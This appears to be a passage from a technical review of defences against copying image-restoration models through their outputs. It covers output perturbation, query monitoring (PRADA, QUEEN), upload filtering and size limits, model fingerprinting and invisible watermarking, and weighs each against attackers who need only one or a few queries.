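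The PSNR figures may be unreliable. Hu and colleagues also tested a strong adversarial perturbation, which severely damaged the victim model's own output images. Across the five tasks, SSIM was between 0.017 and 0.174, but PSNR was always between 27.86 and 28.02 dB. Severely damaged images from five different tasks should not have almost the same pixel error. One possible cause is a common programming mistake, squaring pixel differences in 8-bit arithmetic, which gives about 27.9 dB for unrelated images. If that happened here, the true PSNR losses could be much larger than 4 dB, and SSIM is the better guide.

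This defence can't stop a customer who sees only the returned images from copying the model. The customer receives the same file whether the defence is on or off, so a copy trained on those files would also be the same. Hu and colleagues state that the method works only if the copy relies on matching the victim's internal features. Elsewhere they write that the copies were trained on the victim's outputs, but the defence could not have affected copies trained on outputs alone.

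They also did not test the defence against an attacker who sends only a few chosen queries. They trained their copies on standard datasets and varied the strength of the perturbation and the layers the copy learned from, but not the number or choice of images. An attacker with that much data may not need the victim model. In super-resolution, a ResNet18 network apparently trained without a victim scored 32.07 dB, slightly more than the 31.94 dB of the same network trained to copy an unprotected ResNet18.

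Hu and colleagues present the defence as protection for open-source models, but anyone who can download a model already has it. The defence would be more useful for a service that shares its model's internal features but keeps the weights secret. Photo restoration services that return only a finished picture don't share those features.

### The cost to customers

A defence that alters the returned image has to harm copied models more than it harms customers. Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli measured only the harm to copied models, and did not report how much compression or watermarks increased the difference between the victim's output and the true clean image.

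A rough calculation suggests that compression at quality 75 could reduce quality more for customers than for the copy. Suppose the victim's output is 8 levels from the truth and compression adds an independent error of 4 levels. Customers then receive pictures with an error of √(8² + 4²), or about 8.9 levels. The EDSR copy on BSD100 was 2.9 levels from the victim without compression and 3.6 levels with it. If these differences are also independent of the victim's error, the copy's error against the truth rises only from 8.5 to 8.8 levels. Customers lose about 1 dB of quality and the copy loses about 0.3 dB, so the copy's pictures end up slightly better than the ones the service sells.

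A copy doesn't have to reproduce the provider's alterations. If the provider adds a random change to each output, a flexible copy trained with squared error on enough answers approaches the average output. The customers' average squared error equals the squared error of that average output plus the variation around it, so the copy's error can't be larger than the customers'. If the provider instead makes the same change every time it receives the same picture, a good copy learns to return what customers get. With enough queries, then, the attacker gets pictures no worse than the customers', and altering the outputs can only increase the number of queries needed.

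Hu and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing their method with three simpler ones that do change the victim's pictures. One adds noise to the features, another switches off some channels, and the third applies changes calculated to do the most damage. The table shows SSIM for super-resolution, where the victim and the copy are both ResNet18 networks.

| Alteration | Victim's pictures | Copy's pictures |
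|---|---|---|
| None | 0.831 | 0.824 |
| Noise, mild | 0.641 | 0.422 |
| Noise, strong | 0.382 | 0.329 |
| Channels off, mild | 0.825 | 0.801 |
| Channels off, strong | 0.763 | 0.798 |
| Adversarial, mild | 0.671 | 0.768 |
| Adversarial, strong | 0.094 | 0.772 |

In three of the six altered cases, the copy produced better images than the victim. The strong adversarial change would have made the service useless to customers, yet the copy worked almost as well as before. Mild noise hurt the copy more than the victim here, but it hurt the victim more in low-light and underwater enhancement. These results are only suggestive for an attacker who sees just the images, because the copies may also have learned from the altered features.

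Slowing the attacker down could still be worthwhile. If an alteration that customers barely noticed raised the number of queries needed from one to a thousand, the attack would cost more and be easier to detect. None of these experiments measured how many extra queries a defence would force an attacker to send.

*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes WaveGuard, a network that alters each image from a generator in a single pass, within a limit that the provider sets. The altered image should look the same to viewers but be less useful for training another model.

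This idea would be difficult to transfer to restoration. A slight change in texture may not matter when many pictures would satisfy a text prompt, but a restored photograph has a true original, and a customer who pays to have noise removed may object to a new pattern in its place. Limiting the size of the change also guarantees little protection by itself. If no pixel can change by more than 4 levels, a copy that learned to reproduce the protected outputs exactly would still have a fidelity of at least 36.1 dB to the unprotected ones. The change would have to make the victim's behaviour hard to learn from a few pictures, even though a single picture contains thousands of patches.

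## Defences that watch queries or trace copies

A provider that doesn't want to degrade its restored images can instead look for suspicious customers, or try to prove afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. Most methods for spotting suspicious customers were designed for classifiers, where an attack usually takes thousands of queries.

### How PRADA and QUEEN detect attacks

Some early attacks on classifiers produced recognisable patterns of queries, because an attacker with few photographs would make new queries by changing old ones by a fixed amount. If every pixel of a 28×28 picture moves up or down by 25 levels, the Euclidean distance between the new picture and the old one is always 25 × 28 = 700. Distances between ordinary pictures vary more smoothly, and in *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) expect them to follow roughly a normal distribution.

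PRADA, a detection system, tests whether the distances between a customer's queries follow a normal distribution. For each new query, it records the distance to the customer's most similar earlier query that the classifier put in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which scores their fit to a normal distribution from 0 to 1. A score below a chosen threshold triggers an alarm.

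Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. On digits, with a threshold of 0.96, PRADA caught all three attacks, two within 130 queries and the third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught all four but caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly while approaching it. Customers of a restoration service who upload bursts of nearly identical photographs could also trigger false alarms.

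Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many honest customers. At a threshold of 0.90, 0.6% of blocks of 50 honest queries triggered an alarm. If every block had the same independent risk, a customer who sent 6,000 images would have about a 51% chance of triggering at least one. Juuti and colleagues also found that an attacker could evade detection by sending four to eleven times as many queries.

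QUEEN, the defence by Chen and colleagues that returns misleading class probabilities, first estimates how much of each class a customer has explored. It maps every query to a point z on a plane, where the training pictures of one class form a cluster with centre c. If d̄ is their average distance from the centre, the sensitivity of a query is

sensitivity = ½ · erfc((‖z − c‖ − d̄) / d̄)

The complementary error function, erfc, falls smoothly from 2 to 0 as its input rises, so a query at the centre has a sensitivity of 0.92 and one at distance d̄ has 0.5. Chen and colleagues chose this measure because they found that pictures near the centre of a class trained better classifiers than those near its edge.

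QUEEN then combines the customer's queries in that class:

cumulative sensitivity = (r / d̄)² · (sum of sensitivity² over those queries)

Here r is the radius of the small circle that each query is assumed to cover. Queries farther than d̄ from the centre, or too close to one already recorded, don't count. When the total passes a threshold (0.2 in the main tests), QUEEN starts returning the misleading probabilities. If r is a twentieth of d̄, each query adds at most about 0.0021, so reaching the threshold takes at least about 95 queries in a single class.

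Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN on CIFAR-10 against attackers with 50,000 queries. Copies trained directly on the returned probabilities had 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. But the most successful attack produced a copy with 84.2% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the best copy without a defence. QUEEN also lowered the victim's accuracy from 92.7% to 90.0%, so honest customers lost almost as much accuracy as the most successful attacker did.

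### Why a single photograph is hard to detect

A provider could adapt PRADA to restoration by ignoring classes and comparing each picture with all of the customer's earlier ones. But the test needs more than 100 distances, so it could not detect an attack from the first query. QUEEN alters some answers from the start, but it relies on classes, which a restoration model does not have. It selects queries far from the centre of their class and moves their internal features towards the centre of another.

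The provider could instead record which kinds of patch each customer has had restored. This would fit restoration better, because the copy learns from patches. But if one ordinary photograph were enough to reach the provider's limit, nearly every customer would reach it with their first upload.

Rate limits have the same weakness. A limit of 100 pictures a day would spread the 2,650 queries that Szyller and colleagues sent to their super-resolution victim over 27 days, but it would not affect an attacker who needs only one query.

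Szyller and colleagues argue that even thousands of queries can be hard to recognise as an attack if they are ordinary photographs. They do not report running PRADA on their own queries, but the argument is convincing because PRADA detects synthetic queries, which they did not send.

### Refusing detailed pictures

A provider could also refuse the pictures with the most texture, since these tend to make the best queries. In the experiment with 68 photographs and the SCUNet denoiser, however, 63 of the photographs produced a successful copy. The table shows what a filter would achieve in the provider's best case, where every photograph it refused was one of those 63.

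| Photographs refused | Photographs accepted | Accepted photographs that work as queries | Chance that a random accepted photograph works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 63 | 93% |
| 17 | 51 | 46 | 90% |
| 34 | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| 58 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 63 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Refusing a quarter of the photographs lowers the attacker's chance of success by only 3 percentage points. To halve that chance to about 50%, the provider would have to refuse 58 of the 68, or 85%, and would turn away the same share of its business if customers' pictures resembled this collection. Even then, an attacker who sent two of the ten remaining photographs would have a 78% chance that at least one worked.

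The filter might still prevent the most accurate copies, because those came from photographs with high entropy and low patch similarity. But customers most need a good restoration model for detailed photographs like these. The figures come from one victim model and one collection, so the exact percentages would differ elsewhere.

Noise raises patch entropy, so a denoising service that filtered uploaded images by entropy would also tend to reject the noisiest ones, which it is meant to clean. The provider could avoid this by measuring the entropy of its restored output instead.

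### Tasks that need many queries

Monitoring queries is more promising for blind restoration, where an attacker often needs more than one picture to copy the model. When real damage varied widely between pictures, few copies succeeded even with 20 queries.

PRADA would still start too late to catch an attacker who succeeds with 20 queries. The provider would need a test that works on a few pictures, perhaps one that estimates the type and strength of the damage in each upload. An account whose pictures covered the model's whole range of noise levels or blur in a short time would be worth checking. No published study appears to have tested this on a restoration service, and a legitimate customer, such as a photo archive or a repair shop, might look just as suspicious.

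Repeated scenes would be easier to find. If a customer sends the same photograph twice with different random noise of standard deviation 15, the two versions differ by about 21 levels (15 × √2). Two unrelated photographs whose pixel values each have a standard deviation of 50 differ by about 71 levels, even if they have the same average brightness. Comparing the restored versions would make the match clearer, because the model has removed most of the noise. This check would only help against an attacker who reuses scenes, and it would also flag customers who upload bursts of the same scene.

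An attacker can also divide the queries among several accounts. Chen and colleagues suggest linking these accounts by network address, and they expect a more widely distributed attack to cost significantly more. That expectation is plausible for 50,000 queries, but spreading 20 queries over a few accounts costs very little.

### Limits on size and publication

Smaller pictures generally make worse queries, so a provider could limit the size of uploads. A limit of 128×128 pixels would have stopped single-query copying in the tests with varied damage, but not in most of the tests with fixed damage.

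Few paying customers would accept such a limit. A 12-megapixel photograph (4,000×3,000) has about as many pixels as 732 crops of 128×128. A size limit therefore makes more sense for free trials. The provider would also have to limit the number of trials, because an attacker could otherwise collect many small crops.

Query limits don't protect a model if its owner has already published a suitable input and its output. Spingarn and Michaeli copied two models from published biological examples, using image pairs as small as 256×256 for virtual staining and 320×320 for predicting collagen fibres. Both copies came fairly close to the originals, so keeping published figures this small does not reliably protect a model.

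An owner could publish a smaller crop, or show an input from one picture and an output from another. Spingarn and Michaeli's method needs both images of the same scene, so an unmatched pair would not supply the training data. But buyers and other researchers could then no longer see what the model did to a particular picture. A matched example from a simple, repetitive scene would be a compromise, but nobody appears to have measured how much protection it gives.

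Publishing less helps most when outsiders can't use the model, as with laboratory software sold only to hospitals. If anyone can upload a picture, an attacker can create a matching pair with one query.

### Fingerprints of stolen models

If prevention fails, the owner may still want to prove that a rival's model came from theirs. Quan, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fingerprinting Deep Image Restoration Models*, do this without changing the model or its outputs. They calculate a "critical image" for each model M, which is the picture X that minimises

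‖X − M(D(X))‖² − λ · ‖∇X‖₁

D adds the damage that the model is meant to remove, so the first part measures how badly the model restores X. The second part measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and λ sets its weight. The critical image has as much variation as the model can still restore fairly well. This excludes smooth pictures, which have little variation, and random noise, which is nearly impossible to restore.

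Quan and colleagues start with a 128×128 picture of random noise and adjust it in 5,000 steps. The result has colours and patterns characteristic of the model. They summarise these in 30 numbers and count two models as related if the average squared difference between their numbers is below 0.000139.

The fingerprint was tested on six denoisers and six super-resolution models. No unrelated pair fell below the threshold for a match, though the closest pair was at only 1.11 times the threshold. Each model was then modified in three ways that a thief might use to disguise it: removing small weights, training it a little further, and rounding its weights to 8 bits. The fingerprint still matched in all 36 cases. A fingerprinting method adapted from classifiers failed for every super-resolution model.

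All 36 modified models started from the original model's weights. Quan and colleagues did not test extracted copies, which don't start from those weights. The fingerprint is meant to distinguish models that share an architecture but were trained independently on different data, and it distinguished six such versions of Restormer. It might therefore treat an extracted copy as an unrelated model.

A high-fidelity copy wouldn't necessarily preserve the victim's fingerprint. The copy learns to match the victim on ordinary damaged photographs, but a critical image is deliberately unlike a photograph, so two models could restore photographs almost identically and still have very different critical images. Calculating the fingerprints of the copies made by Spingarn and Michaeli would be a simple way to test this.

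The method also requires the suspect model's internals, or at least the gradients of its output with respect to its input. An owner who can only send images to a rival's website would need the rival's cooperation, or perhaps a court order, to calculate the fingerprint.

### Invisible marks in the output

Hiding a mark in every restored picture would avoid this problem if copied models learned to reproduce the mark. The owner could then look for it in pictures that the rival publishes or sells.

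Szyller and colleagues tried four ways of marking copies of image translation models, and none worked. Three were adaptations of DAWN, a scheme for classifiers that deliberately returns a few wrong answers and later checks whether a suspect model repeats them. For 0.5% of queries, the researchers blurred the returned picture, removed its colour or added text. Traces of these changes appeared early in the copy's training and then disappeared. This approach would be even less useful against attackers who send a single query, because 99.5% of them would receive an unaltered picture.

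The fourth attempt was to hide a sequence of bits in every returned picture. Either the network meant to hide the bits produced random pixels, or the detector did no better than guessing. The mark never worked in the victim's own pictures, so this test can't show whether a copy would have reproduced a working one.

They also added noise calculated to mislead the victim's discriminator, but the copy still trained normally. To design more effective noise, the provider would need to know the copy's architecture, which the attacker can change. They concluded that no existing extraction defence suited image translation, because those defences relied on unusual queries, class probabilities or marks that copies did not learn.

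Later watermarking research offers a partial answer. One network, the encoder, adds a faint pattern to each restored picture, and another, the decoder, recovers the owner's logo from it. An, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Decoder Gradient Shield*, describe a training loss that, for one marked and one unmarked picture with equal weights, amounts to

‖Decoder(Y) − W‖² + ‖Decoder(S) − W₀‖² + ‖Y − X‖²

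X is the restored picture, Y is the same picture with the mark, S is any unmarked picture, W is the logo and W₀ is a blank image. The decoder is trained to return the logo for marked pictures and a blank for all others, and training also keeps Y close to X. An and colleagues cite earlier work in which the decoder also recovered the logo from pictures produced by a copied model trained on marked outputs. This result addresses the objection that copied models don't learn marks, at least for the attacks tested in that work.

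The decoder creates a new risk if the owner lets outsiders use it to check pictures, because its answers can help an attacker learn to remove the mark. An and colleagues protect it by slightly changing the logo it returns. In the simplest version, if the true answer at one pixel is Z and the logo's value there is W, the protected decoder returns

W − p · (Z − W)

where p is a positive number. With W = 100, Z = 104 and p = 0.5, it returns 98. If an attacker's change to the picture moves the true answer up towards a white blank, the returned value moves down, so training on these answers goes in the wrong direction. In practice, p is far below 1, so an honest user sees almost exactly the right logo.

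The 2025 tests covered rain removal and style transfer on 256×256 greyscale pictures. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to colour, added text-to-image generation and developed two further versions that alter the decoder's input or one of its internal layers. It reports that the owner could still recover the mark from every picture after the removal attempts tested. These tests used pictures from the provider's own model, not from a copy of it, and the protection does not cover attacks that avoid the decoder. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can remove such marks with a 100% success rate while preserving good image quality.

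No published test appears to show whether a hidden mark survives in a copy trained on one or a few pictures. If the encoder bases the pattern on the surrounding texture, every patch is an example of how to add the mark, and the copy might learn it. If the pattern depends on position, the copy has the same difficulty as with a visible watermark.

A copy could also pass the usual fidelity test without reproducing the mark. Suppose the mark changes the pixels by 2 levels (root mean square), and an unmarked copy otherwise differs from the victim by 4 levels. If the two differences are independent, the copy's total error is √(4² + 2²), about 4.5 levels, still below the limit of 5. The decoder might still recover a mark weaker than the copy's errors, because it combines evidence from many pixels. A researcher could test this by training copies on one, ten and a hundred marked pictures and running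 the decoder on their outputs.

Even a mark that survives helps only if the owner can obtain pictures made by the copy. Szyller and colleagues note that a mark could deter someone who wants to launch a competing service but would not stop the attack. An attacker who keeps both the copy and its pictures private would probably never be caught this way.
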